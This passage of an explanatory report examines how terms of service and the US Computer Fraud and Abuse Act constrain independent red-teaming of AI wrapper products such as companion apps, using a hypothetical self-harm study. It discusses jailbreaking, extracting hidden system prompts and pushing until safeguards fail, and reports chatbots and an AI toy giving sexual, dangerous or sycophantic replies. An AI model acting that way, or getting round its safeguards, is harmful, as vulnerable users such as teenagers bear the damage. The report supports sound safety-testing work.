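# Terms of Service and the Independent Testing of AI Wrapper Products

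## What is an AI wrapper product, and what does testing one involve?

An AI wrapper product is an application whose AI comes from a model that another company, the model provider, trains and runs. This model is called the product's underlying model. The company that builds and sells the application is the wrapper developer. Its software sends each user's message to the model provider through an API, a programming interface that takes in requests and returns the model's replies, and shows the user the reply.

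Wrapper products vary widely. Snapchat's My AI, a chatbot that appears among a user's friends, launched in 2023 on OpenAI's technology. CoCounsel, a research assistant for lawyers, launched the same year on OpenAI's GPT-4. Kumma, a teddy bear that the Singapore company FoloToy sold for $99, used GPT-4o for conversation, according to The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*. OpenAI suspended FoloToy from its service after a consumer group tested the bear.

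Anyone who uses such a product accepts its terms of service, a contract with the company that runs it. The contract usually includes a usage policy, which lists forbidden uses. Both can hinder independent evaluation, the testing of a released system by people its maker neither employs nor directs. They most hinder red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

Testing GPT-4o alone doesn't settle how Kumma talks to a child, because a good deal between the model and the child can affect what the bear says. Testers therefore need to buy the bear and test it directly, which is why the toy company's terms matter.

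### The layers between user and model

| Layer | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Shows or speaks the reply; carries warnings and report buttons | Wrapper developer |
| Age check | Asks for or estimates the user's age; may switch on a restricted mode | Wrapper developer |
| Developer's filters | Block or replace messages on the way in or out; may add a crisis message | Wrapper developer |
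| System prompt | Hidden instructions that go to the model ahead of the user's messages | Wrapper developer |
| Retrieved documents | Text that the software looks up and adds to the request, such as case law | Wrapper developer, and users who upload files |
| Tools | Functions the model can call, such as web search | Wrapper developer chooses them; other companies may run them |
| Provider's filters | Screen requests and answers at the API | Model provider, or the cloud company that hosts the model |
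| Underlying model | Writes the answer | Model provider; the wrapper developer picks which model to use |

The protections that the wrapper developer adds (a cautious system prompt, filters, an age check, crisis messages) are the application-layer safeguards.

Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, point out that each party in such a chain can generally see only the parts it manages. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database supplies the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside AI service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a crisis reply while a formal report is filed. A tester who examined only the language model would have found nothing wrong, because it did what it was asked to do.

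A wrapper developer shapes the model's behavior mainly through the system prompt, which companies rarely publish. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, gathered 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, most of them leaked or reconstructed. They classified about 5% of the words as safety policy and 58% as tools and protocols. These figures are rough because their classifier labeled only 35 of 48 sample passages correctly. Even a published prompt may be a small part of what the model receives. For five Claude models, the prompts Anthropic published averaged about 3,000 words, while the leaked versions averaged about 20,000.

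The provider's filters depend on the route a request takes. Microsoft's Azure cloud also serves OpenAI's models, and *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) notes that Azure turns on a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API lacks. So two wrapper products can run on the same model with different protection. Providers also monitor traffic. In a statement carried by FOX Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI said that its rules bind every developer on its API and that it monitors them. Testers' forbidden prompts reach the provider under the wrapper developer's account, so a test could get the developer into trouble too.

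### Why testing the model isn't enough

In *Auditing large language models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) distinguished model audits, which examine a language model before its release, from application audits, which examine the products that companies build on it, and called for both. Most testers have kept to testing models, because a script can cheaply send thousands of prompts through an API.

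Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) object in *Measuring What Matters* that this skips the parts that shape an application's behavior. They work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and tested their method on two of its public-facing chatbots with a bank of 35,200 hostile prompts. The chatbots responded notably differently, which the team attributed to differences in configuration and context. Their claim that system prompts and retrieved documents can weaken safety, however, relies on other people's experiments.

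*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means adding looked-up documents to a request.) Llama-3-8B, a small open model, gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without the paragraphs and 9.2% with them. Results changed markedly for eight of the eleven models, although only about 5% of the sets of paragraphs contained a harmful answer. One model turned a passage about police putting GPS trackers on cars into advice on evading pursuit.

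These are older models, and the effect is less uniform than that paper suggests. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models with no documents, documents containing the dangerous answer, harmless documents on the same topic, and random documents. Unsafe answers were most common when the documents contained the dangerous answer and least common when the documents were random. Harmless documents on the same topic made some models less safe, while others stayed about the same or became safer. This makes it hard to predict how a model and documents will behave in combination from how each behaves alone. The study included no commercial models because its questions would have violated the APIs' terms of service.

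System prompts also have large effects, though not always useful ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found that they mostly change how willing a model is to refuse, and do much less to improve its ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. A wrapper developer who writes a stricter prompt should therefore expect more refusals of both dangerous and harmless requests. The effects are larger when models use tools. In the experiments of *Mind the GAP* (2026), GPT-5.2's rate of safe tool use was 16% under a system prompt that encouraged using tools and 73% under one that stressed safety. Claude's rate ranged from 74% to 95%. If a provider reported only one rate for GPT-5.2, a wrapper developer's customers would learn very little from it.

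### What happens when researchers compare the two

In 2026, three teams ran the same prompts through a chat product and through the matching API. The largest comparison, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), covered ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, but the gap was much larger in some cases. On a test of sycophancy, which checks whether a model sides with the storyteller in both of two opposite versions of a dispute, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points better through the API than on the website.

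Wang and colleagues tried to close the gap by copying the product's settings into the API. They added system prompts that had circulated publicly, but the average gap, ignoring its direction, only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) has the most relevant numbers on users in distress. The study held 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with a simulated user sliding into delusion or conspiracy theories. GPT-4o pointed the user to outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. With GPT-5 the overall difference was smaller, and the chat version behaved worse. The 40 is surely imprecise, since there were only 14 conversations per condition. Still, a researcher who had tested only the API would have judged ChatGPT too harshly with GPT-4o and too favorably with GPT-5.

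In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) found accuracy gaps of only two or three points between ChatGPT and its API, and on one benchmark the gap reversed when they turned on web search. A prompt that was refused in one setting was often answered in another.

Part of these gaps may come from different models running under the same name. *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall's study of what providers disclose about changes after release, shows why Wang and colleagues could not rule this out. Seven of the providers it scored run both a chatbot and an API, and none of the seven discloses which snapshot (a fixed version of the model) the chatbot is using at a given time.

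All of these chatbots are the providers' own, so none of these findings measure a wrapper product. The version problem still applies to wrappers, in a slightly different form. A wrapper developer has more control over the model version than a ChatGPT user, because all nine providers in *Silent Updates* offer dated or otherwise versioned model names through their APIs, and the developer can often request a fixed one. The developer can also request an alias, a name that the provider re-points to newer models. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Someone using the app usually can't see which option the developer chose, or whether the developer has since switched to another provider.

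The size of the gap is harder to generalize to other products. A wrapper that adds little more than a short system prompt might behave more like the API than ChatGPT does. A companion app with a persona, a memory of past chats and an age check probably differs from the API more. These are guesses, and measuring the gap for a given app requires testing it.

### An application can be safer than its model

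Testing only the plain chatbot can also overstate how often a product built on the same model gives harmful replies. *SAGE* (Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues, 2025) argues for testing each application separately, and gives the example of a self-harm test that would come out differently for a plain chatbot and a cooking assistant. Its experiments tested seven models, each set up by system prompt as a plain chatbot, a medical specialist and a financial specialist, across 6,300 conversations with a simulated hostile user. The plain chatbot produced at least one harmful reply in 11.0% of conversations, the medical specialist in 6.3% and the financial specialist in 3.6%. The paper suggests that the specialists did better because they stuck to their subject.

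So a tester who attributed the plain models' failure rate to the financial assistant would have overstated its risk threefold. These were research set-ups, not products on sale, but real products have further protections that can't be observed through the API. Goh and colleagues mention requiring users to log in, which can deter abuse of a chatbot that scores badly on hostile prompts. Another protection is alerts to parents, which OpenAI offers in its own product, ChatGPT for Teens. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* that these alerts failed when the watchdog group Common Sense Media tested the product, a failure that API calls could not have revealed.

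### The example study

A hypothetical study illustrates the legal questions. A university researcher wants to know how a companion app, a wrapper product that offers conversation with an artificial friend, responds to users who talk about self-harm. The researcher opens 20 accounts, giving some of them a teenager's age, and uses a script to run 25 conversations about self-harm on each account, 500 in total. The researcher then publishes the failure rate, which is the share of conversations in which the app encouraged self-harm, described a method, or never directed the user to help.

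This is an ordinary design. Wang and colleagues opened eleven new accounts, used browser software to operate the websites, repeated every prompt five times and limited themselves to 150 queries in three hours. They warn that platforms' terms may restrict such automation, even for research. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants paste messages into ChatGPT by hand, which avoids using a script but would be very slow for 500 long conversations. In the example study, the accounts, the false ages, the script, the subject matter and the publication could each violate a different term.

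The researcher can observe a fair amount:

- the full text of every reply, and how it changes as a conversation gets longer
- whether a crisis message or a helpline number appears, and at which turn
- whether the sign-up form accepts a teenager, and whether the teenage accounts get different replies from the adult ones
- how often the same script produces a different result on a second run
- whether the company suspends any of the accounts.

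From the 500 conversations, the researcher can estimate a failure rate with a margin of error. If 25 fail, the rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.4% to 7.3% if the conversations are independent. They may not be, because conversations from one account can share a memory, and the company may have put different accounts into different trial versions of the app.

The researcher cannot see most of how the product works. They do not know the system prompt, which model or snapshot answered, what the software retrieved, or whether a filter replaced the model's answer with a safer one. They also cannot tell whether a conversation sent an alert to the company's staff, or whether the app estimates ages from behavior and had already stopped treating the teenage accounts as belonging to teenagers. Because the 500 scripts were written to probe for failures, their results cannot be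 used to estimate how often real users encounter one.

The gaps matter most when the product's behavior changes. If the researcher repeats the study a month later and the failure rate has dropped from 5% to 1%, the wrapper developer may have rewritten the system prompt, or the provider may have updated the model under the same name. Someone at the company may also have read the first paper and blocked its exact phrases. The researcher may not be able to tell these explanations apart from outside the company.

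## What do the terms of service forbid?

The researcher in the example study would have to follow the rules of at least two companies. They would accept the companion app's terms of service by opening an account, and the underlying model's provider has rules for anyone whose messages reach the model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for instance, covers "the end users of products or services integrating Claude" as well as Anthropic's own customers. Wrapper developers have to require their users to follow such rules, so this section starts with the providers' wording.

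That wording changes often. The November 26, 2026 text of Anthropic's policy had been in force for two weeks, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. Companies that use Anthropic's API also accept its *Commercial Terms of Service* (text of November 23, 2026). The contract for OpenAI's API is the company's *Services Agreement*. A newer version replaced the May 1, 2025 text on January 1, 2026. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the consumer contract for ChatGPT, took effect the same day.

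### Getting around safeguards

The providers forbid much of what red teamers do. Anthropic bans "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs (e.g., jailbreaking or prompt injection)" without its prior authorization. Jailbreaking means prompting a model to break its safety rules, and prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that the model will read. In its API agreement of May 2025, OpenAI told customers not to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". The ChatGPT terms of January 2026 apply the same phrase to consumers.

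Anthropic says its policy is meant to prevent uses that "create or contribute to real-world harm". The ban on jailbreaking serves that purpose, because a jailbreak that works for a researcher will also work for other people. But the ban has no standing exception for people who look for harmful answers in order to report them. Anthropic asks users to email it about harmful outputs they come across, but they need permission before jailbreaking a model to find them.

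The scripts determine how much of the example study this rules out. If the simulated user says that they have been hurting themselves and then waits for an answer, the researcher isn't bypassing anything, because the app's safeguards exist to handle that message. A script that tells the companion to play a character with no rules is a jailbreak. It is hard to say whether long conversations in which the user keeps pushing until the safeguards fail also count as bypassing them. A cautious researcher would leave those conversations out, and so wouldn't learn how the app treats a persistent teenager.

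### Reverse engineering

OpenAI forbids ChatGPT users from trying to "discover the source code or underlying components of our Services", and it counts its models, algorithms and systems among those components. Anthropic tells API customers not to "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services". The word "duplicate" suggests that the rule is meant to stop people from copying the product. Anthropic's usage policy also forbids unauthorized distillation, which means training a model on Claude's outputs.

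A researcher can count failures in 500 conversations without any reverse engineering, but explaining the failures might require it. To find out whether a bad answer came from the system prompt or from the model, the researcher could try to get the app to repeat its hidden instructions, or could compare its answers with those of known models. On a broad reading, a system prompt is an "underlying component", so the developer of a companion app whose terms use OpenAI's wording could object to the first method and perhaps to the second. OpenAI's consumer terms make an exception where the law forbids such a restriction, but don't specify where that is.

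### Automated access

OpenAI forbids ChatGPT's users to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". In its consumer terms, Anthropic forbids users to "crawl, scrape, or otherwise harvest data", and allows automated access only through an API key or with its explicit permission. An API is meant for software, so the providers limit the volume of API requests instead. OpenAI's 2025 agreement, for example, barred developers from getting around rate limits.

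Neither company gives a reason in the clause. One likely reason is to prevent copying, since distilling a model takes a great many outputs. Another is probably cost, because a script can use far more of a flat-price consumer subscription than a person would. Anthropic separately bans services that "route requests through consumer subscriptions", and its API terms let it suspend a customer whose service would become materially more expensive to provide.

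A ban on scripts makes it much harder to test applications than to test models. A researcher can pay for API access to GPT or Claude and run scripted tests within the API's rules. But a companion app's age check, filters and crisis messages exist only in the app. If the app's terms forbid scripts and it has no API of its own, the researcher has to type each test message by hand.

### What typing by hand costs

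Suppose that the researcher obeys such a ban, holds a number of conversations by hand and sees no failures. That doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table shows the bound for three study sizes, assuming that a 20-turn conversation takes 20 minutes to type.

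| Conversations, none of them a failure | Failure rates ruled out (95%) | Time by hand | Chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | above 5% | 20 hours | 94% |
| 500 | above 0.6% | 167 hours | 61% |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% | 1,000 hours | 5% |

One person can reasonably test sixty conversations in a week, but that is too few to distinguish an app that never fails from one that fails in 4% of conversations. Three thousand would take one person 25 working weeks, while a script could finish them in days, depending on the app's rate limits. If an app held a million such conversations a year, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures, and a manual test of sixty would most likely have found none.

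Comparing groups requires even larger samples. The researcher in the example study also wants to know whether teenage accounts get worse treatment than adult ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 10%, the researcher would need about 430 conversations in each group, 860 in all. Typing them would take about 287 hours.

### Several accounts and false ages

OpenAI requires ChatGPT's users to give "accurate and complete information" when they register, and forbids them to share an account. Anthropic forbids multiple accounts only when the aim is to "avoid detection, circumvent product guardrails", or to send the same or similar inputs that would break its usage policy anyway. So it wouldn't object to 20 accounts in themselves, but it could object if they all sent near-identical requests for methods of self-harm. Anthropic also forbids automated account creation,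 so the researcher should at least open the accounts by hand.

The false ages are harder to defend. An adult who registers as a 15-year-old has given inaccurate information, whatever the motive. Age rules mostly aim to keep children from passing as adults, and the researcher does the reverse, but OpenAI's wording applies to both. To test without false ages, researchers would have to recruit real teenagers and have them discuss self-harm with an app that may respond badly, and an ethics board would be unlikely to approve that.

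The terms for the researcher's own tools can also be a problem, because many such studies use a second model to play the user. Anthropic's child safety rules list "generating content designed to impersonate a minor" as a form of facilitating grooming. Read literally, that phrase covers a researcher who has Claude write the teenager's lines, although the researcher is not grooming anyone and the context of the rule suggests that Anthropic didn't have this case in mind.

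Limiting a tester to one account also means each new conversation adds less information, because conversations that share a memory tend to resemble each other. The usual correction divides the number of conversations by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of conversations per account and r is how strongly they correlate. With a modest r of 0.05, 500 conversations on 20 accounts are equivalent to about 227 independent ones, and a tester who sees no failures can rule out failure rates above roughly 1.3%. The same 500 on a single account are equivalent to about 19, and the tester can rule out only rates above about 15%.

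### Forbidden content

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (effective October 29, 2025) forbid "suicide, self-harm, or disordered eating promotion or facilitation" under the heading "Protect people". Anthropic's policy forbids users to "promote, facilitate, or glamorize suicide or self-harm, such as soliciting methods".

The last two words matter because the example study counts describing a method as a failure. The researcher can test for encouragement and for missing help without promoting anything, since the simulated user only has to describe their distress. But directly testing whether the app will describe a method requires asking for one, which is soliciting. To stay within Anthropic's policy, a researcher could record only the methods the app describes unprompted. The resulting failure rate would leave out users who ask for methods, and they may be the ones in most danger.

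### Security probing

Anthropic also forbids using its products to find or exploit vulnerabilities "without authorization of the system owner". This rule is meant to protect other people's systems and data. The policy exempts work on systems that the researcher owns or has the owner's permission to test, and work within an authorized bug bounty program (a standing offer to pay for reports of security flaws) or vulnerability disclosure policy.

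The example study sends ordinary messages through the ordinary interface, so this rule barely applies to it. The rule would be more relevant if the researcher intercepted the app's traffic to see whether the age check does anything, or tried to make the companion reveal another user's chats. The second test is important because people tell the app secrets.

A broader rule in the same policy applies to researchers who use Claude as a tool. It prohibits behavior that would "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". If the companion app forbids scripts and a researcher has Claude write or run one, the researcher has probably broken Anthropic's policy as well as the app's terms, even if the app runs on another company's model.

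### Competing products, benchmarks and publication

Anthropic forbids API customers to "access the Services to build a competing product or service". OpenAI forbids using outputs to develop competing models. Both rules guard against copying, and neither mentions benchmarks.

Abraham and Bucknall report that Cohere, which sells models to businesses, forbids access "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". They found similar wording at Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models and so may sit between a wrapper product and its underlying model. Of the nine providers in *Silent Updates*, they count six that restrict benchmarking, but only Cohere does so explicitly. They include the other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) because they think these companies' bans on competing products "can plausibly extend to benchmarking activity". The remaining three,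 Meta, DeepSeek and AI21, permit it. Despite its explicit ban, Cohere had the highest percentage score for disclosure of the nine.

The count of six is therefore partly an interpretation, and how convincing it is depends on who is testing. A rival laboratory that benchmarks Claude to improve its own model is close to what Anthropic's clause describes, and Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause in 2025. A startup that sells safety tests is a borderline case. A university researcher who publishes a failure rate isn't building a competing product, so the five clauses would have to be read very broadly to cover the example study. An explicit clause like Cohere's would easily cover it, whether or not the researcher was competing with the company.

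Publishing the transcripts raises the separate question of who owns them. OpenAI gives ChatGPT's users ownership of the output, but its terms require them to follow a sharing and publication policy, which OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page describes as covering "permitted sharing, publication, and research access". With a wrapper product, the provider gives ownership of the output to its customer, the wrapper developer. Whether the app's users may publish what the companion told them then depends on the developer's contract.

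The terms of Mistral, the French model developer, go further than most. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms that six chatbots applied to consumers in the European Union in November 2025. Mistral's terms forbade the "customer" to report a serious incident to an authority unless AI law required it. The rule may have been meant for business customers, but the terms didn't say so. A tester who took the rule literally could publish a paper about a dangerous failure but hesitate to report it to a regulator.

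### Are the applications' terms stricter than the API terms?

The two kinds of contract differ on automation at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but they differ little on most other points. For Google, the best evidence comes from Pandit and colleagues and from *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026), in which a team based at the University of Bath compared five providers in November 2025. A dash marks a point that neither study covers.

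| Rule | OpenAI, API (May 2025 version) | OpenAI, ChatGPT (January 2026) | Anthropic, API (November 2026) | Anthropic, Claude apps (usage policy of November 2026; consumer terms undated) | Google, Gemini app and AI policy (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting around safeguards | Banned | Banned | Banned without authorization | Banned without authorization | "Platform abuse" banned; jailbreaking not named |
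| Reverse engineering | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | Unclear |
| Scripts | Allowed within limits | Automated extraction banned | Allowed | Banned without an API key or permission | – |
| Accounts | Accurate details; one user per account | Accurate details; no sharing | Several accounts banned for evasion | Several accounts banned for evasion | – |
| Self-harm | Promotion and facilitation banned | Promotion and facilitation banned | Also bans soliciting methods | Also bans soliciting methods | Banned |
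| Competing use | No competing models from outputs | No competing models from outputs | No competing products | No competing products | Restricted, as Abraham and Bucknall read it |

ChatGPT and the Claude apps are the providers' own products, so the table shows how a company treats two ways of accessing its own model. The closest product to a wrapper in these studies is Microsoft's Copilot, which is built on OpenAI's models. Pandit and colleagues found that its terms ban jailbreaking and reverse engineering, as ChatGPT's do. Neither study covers a companion app, a legal assistant or a coding tool from a smaller company. Such a company has good reason to copy its provider's bans and is free to add others, such as a ban on benchmarking. How many do so is unknown, so a tester has to read each contract.

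The Bath study by Davidson and colleagues sorted five providers' rules into 15 categories. Anthropic had rules in all 15, OpenAI in 13, Google in 10, DeepSeek in 8 and xAI in 7. Only four categories appeared in all five companies' rules: illegal activity, violence and hate, child safety, and abuse of the platform. The rules on platform abuse often prohibited breaking through guardrails, and the team concluded that red teaming would be prohibited despite its importance.

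A policy that lists more categories can leave a tester better off than a short one, because it is easier to see what falls outside it. Many of the "gray areas" that the Bath team found come from brief or general wording. OpenAI, for example, forbade work for national security purposes without its review, and the team found no direct link for requesting one. Anthropic forbids systems that infer the emotions of a "natural person", with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. That could affect studies of real users' chats, though not the example study, whose user is simulated. The team inferred the effects on research from the documents, and says that interviews with affected researchers should come next.

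Even careful readers struggle to interpret these documents. Pandit and colleagues had two people annotate each chatbot's terms, 21 documents in all. In 29 cases the two recorded different answers, and in another 57 only one recorded an answer. According to the paper's text, Google is the only company that does not explicitly ban reverse engineering, but the results table on the website for AI Accountability Lab's *Terms of (Ab)Use* lists reverse engineering as not allowed at all six. All six companies could suspend or terminate a user for a breach, but none explained which breaches would lead to which penalty.

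### How the contracts stack

At least two contracts govern a tester's access to a model through a wrapper product. The tester accepts the wrapper developer's terms, and the developer accepts the model provider's. Permission from one company doesn't bind the other.

Suppose the companion app runs on Claude and its developer welcomes the example study. The developer can waive its own rules on scripts, accounts and ages, but only Anthropic can authorize jailbreaking. Anthropic may suspend a developer's access if "Customer or any User" breaks the usage policy, so one tester's prompts could, in principle, take the app offline for everybody. The developer also can't help with reverse engineering, because Anthropic forbids customers to "support any third party's attempt" at it.

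In OpenAI's 2025 agreement, developers promised that they "will not permit End Users to" bypass safety mitigations, so a developer that gave a red teamer written consent to do so would have broken its own contract. OpenAI could also ask the developer to suspend the tester's account, and could suspend it directly if the developer was slow to act.

Developers also have a financial reason to refuse outside testing. Anthropic's terms require a developer to defend Anthropic against third-party claims that arise when the developer's users violate the usage policy. OpenAI's 2025 agreement generally barred each side from claiming indirect losses, such as lost profits, from the other, but it made an exception for a developer's breach of the use restrictions. A small company that runs a companion app gains little from an outsider's test and takes on some of the risk.

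Even if Anthropic authorized the jailbreak prompts, the app's own rules on scripts and false ages would still apply, so the researcher needs permission from both companies. Sometimes a third company must also agree, because a cloud host or reseller between the app and the model may have its own terms, as Together AI does.

Developers of apps that run inside ChatGPT agree to OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025, updated December 17), which allow OpenAI to "review or test an App" at any time to check its quality and compliance with the rules. Outside testers get no such right. They use the app under OpenAI's consumer terms and any terms the developer adds.

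Whether a court would hold a user to a policy that only the developer signed is a separate question, and some companies promise in advance not to enforce parts of their terms against researchers. More immediately, researchers need to find out which provider to ask for permission. OpenAI's 2025 agreement made this harder by barring both parties from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. If the developer changes providers during a study, the researcher needs the new provider's permission.

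## Is breaking the terms a crime?

A researcher who runs the example study without permission breaks at least one contract. In the United States, that is probably not a crime, as long as the app lets anyone sign up and the company hasn't told the researcher to stay away. The most relevant law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. Prosecutors have used it to charge people with hacking for breaking a website's rules, and the courts have only partly ruled that out.

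### How a broken contract came to look like hacking

The CFAA makes it a crime to get information from a computer by deliberately using it "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". The first phrase refers to outsiders, who have no right to use the computer at all, and the second to insiders who are allowed to use it but obtain or alter information in it that they are not "entitled so to obtain or alter".

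The first version, passed in 1984, protected only government computers and computers holding financial or national security data. Since 1996 the law has covered practically every computer connected to the internet, including the servers of a companion app. But Congress never defined "authorization", which made it possible to argue that a breach of contract is hacking. On this view, the owner of a website decides who may use it and gives permission only to people who follow the terms of service. Someone who breaks the terms would then be using a computer without permission, which is a crime.

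Judge John Bates recounted one such prosecution in *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Lori Drew had lied about her age and created a false account on the social network Myspace to bully her daughter's teenage classmate. A jury acquitted Drew of a felony but convicted her of a misdemeanor for breaking Myspace's terms. In 2009 the trial judge threw out the conviction, ruling that the CFAA would be unconstitutionally vague if it covered every such breach.

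A first offense under the CFAA carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for financial gain, took information worth more than $5,000, or was furthering another crime or a tort (a civil wrong, such as fraud). Later offenses carry up to ten years. The law also lets a company sue if a violation cost it at least $5,000 within a year.

On a similar question, four regional appeals courts had held that employees could be committing a crime when they looked up company data for a reason their employer forbade, and three had held that they weren't.

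### The researchers who sued first

The case closest to the example study began in June 2016. Four university researchers and the publisher of The Intercept, a news site, sued the US Attorney General with help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). They wanted to test whether housing and job websites discriminate, and feared prosecution for the methods they needed.

Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, planned to study job sites such as LinkedIn, Monster and Glassdoor. They would create profiles of fictitious job seekers, have them apply for fictitious jobs, and compare how each site's algorithm ranked the applicants. If profiles that differed only in race or gender got consistently different ranks, the site was probably discriminating. The fake jobs would carry a warning not to apply, and the researchers would delete everything afterwards.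 All the sites banned fake profiles. Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios planned a similar study of housing sites, using bots that would browse like people of different races.

The ACLU's case page, *Sandvig v. Barr*, compares these plans to the tests that civil rights groups have long run offline, in which two people who differ only in race apply for the same home or job. Courts and Congress have encouraged those tests, but using the same method online seemed to carry a risk of prison.

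Nobody had charged the researchers, so the government argued that they had no reason to fear prosecution. It pointed to a 2014 policy under which prosecution over terms of service alone "may not be warranted". Judge Bates wanted a firmer assurance. A senior Justice Department official then swore that he did not expect such a prosecution, but later testified that it wasn't impossible. Mislove, one of the researchers, testified that he worried about exposing his students to criminal charges.

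In the 2018 ruling, Bates read the CFAA as limiting which information people access, not why or how they use it. On that reading, the researchers could record public pages with a script and use bots, which he regarded as tools for collecting what a person could collect by hand. But he decided that fictitious accounts would violate the CFAA, because an account gives access to information that other visitors can't see. He let Wilson and Mislove proceed with their claim that punishing them for the fake accounts would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and dismissed all the other claims.

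### Bates changes his mind

In March 2020, Bates reconsidered the accounts in *Sandvig v. Barr*, the court's final ruling in the case, and held that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the CFAA.

He started from the idea that the internet has public areas, which anyone may enter, and private ones, which require permission. The dispute was over what separates them. The government argued that a notice on a homepage would do, if it made entry conditional on agreeing to even one term. Bates gave three reasons for rejecting this:

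- Terms of service don't give people fair warning of what is criminal, because they are long, dense and liable to change.
- Each website would become "its own criminal jurisdiction", with private companies deciding what the crimes were.
- The statute is ambiguous, and courts read ambiguous criminal laws narrowly. A narrow reading also avoided having to decide whether the law violated the First Amendment.

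Bates concluded that a user acts without authorization only by bypassing an "authentication gate", such as a password check that confirms the user is the person with rights to the information. Wilson and Mislove would not be bypassing one, even though their accounts would contain false details, because they would log in with the passwords of accounts they had opened themselves and would pay any fee the sites charged. For much the same reasons, he held that they would not be exceeding authorized access either.

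This helps testers, but the protection is limited. Bates found that the researchers' plan was legal, so he dismissed the case as moot without deciding the First Amendment question. His reading of the statute does not bind other courts, and it did not establish a constitutional right to test. ACLU of D.C.'s *Sandvig v. Barr* points out that no court order stopped the government from prosecuting the researchers if it still disagreed with his reading.

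Bates also didn't rule on testers who sign up with a real business's details, as Wilson had once done on CareerBuilder, or on testers who continue after the website sends a cease-and-desist letter, a written demand to stop. The law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA* that the researchers might be committing a crime from the moment such a letter arrived. He wouldn't have joined their team without the websites' cooperation.

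### Van Buren and the open footnote

The researchers appealed, hoping for firmer protection, but the Supreme Court took up the CFAA first, in a case about a Georgia police sergeant. Nathan Van Buren had agreed to look up a license plate for an acquaintance in return for about $5,000. The acquaintance was working with the FBI. Van Buren used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A court sentenced him to 18 months in prison for exceeding authorized access.

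The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in June 2021. Justice Barrett (2021), in *Van Buren v. United States*, focused on the word "so" in "entitled so to obtain". The government thought it referred to any limit on a person's right to information, such as a workplace rule about purposes. Barrett thought it referred only to what the statute had just mentioned, using a computer that the person is authorized to access. Under her reading, an employee violates the CFAA by taking a file from a folder their login doesn't open, but not by taking one from a folder it does open, even for a forbidden purpose.

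Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or can't enter a system, or a part of it, and their motives don't matter. The government's reading would have made it a crime to breach private agreements. The Congressional Research Service notes that these could have included terms of service.

But in a footnote to Barrett's opinion, the Court left open whether only "technological (or 'code-based') limitations" can put a gate down, or whether "limits contained in contracts or policies" can too. For that reason, the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, which quotes the footnote in its *Employers Review SCOTUS 2020-21 Term*, advised companies to keep their written policies.

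The ACLU of D.C. treats *Van Buren* as confirming its victory. It reads the decision to mean that the CFAA doesn't apply to people who have authorized access to a system and then misuse it, "for example, by violating its terms of service". The organization dropped the appeal.

The ACLU's reading is right about most of the terms that restrict testers. A ban on self-harm prompts, scripts or benchmarks limits what people do once they have access, much as the police department's rule did. But the ACLU is too confident about terms that decide who may have access. If a companion app's terms exclude anyone whose account the company has ever suspended, but its software doesn't check, a court could still hold that the contract alone makes those people's access unauthorized. Such a ruling would fit poorly with the rest of Barrett's opinion, where she objects to importing limits from private agreements,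 but the footnote allows it.

### After a demand to stop

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has decided two important cases in which a company told someone to stop accessing its website.

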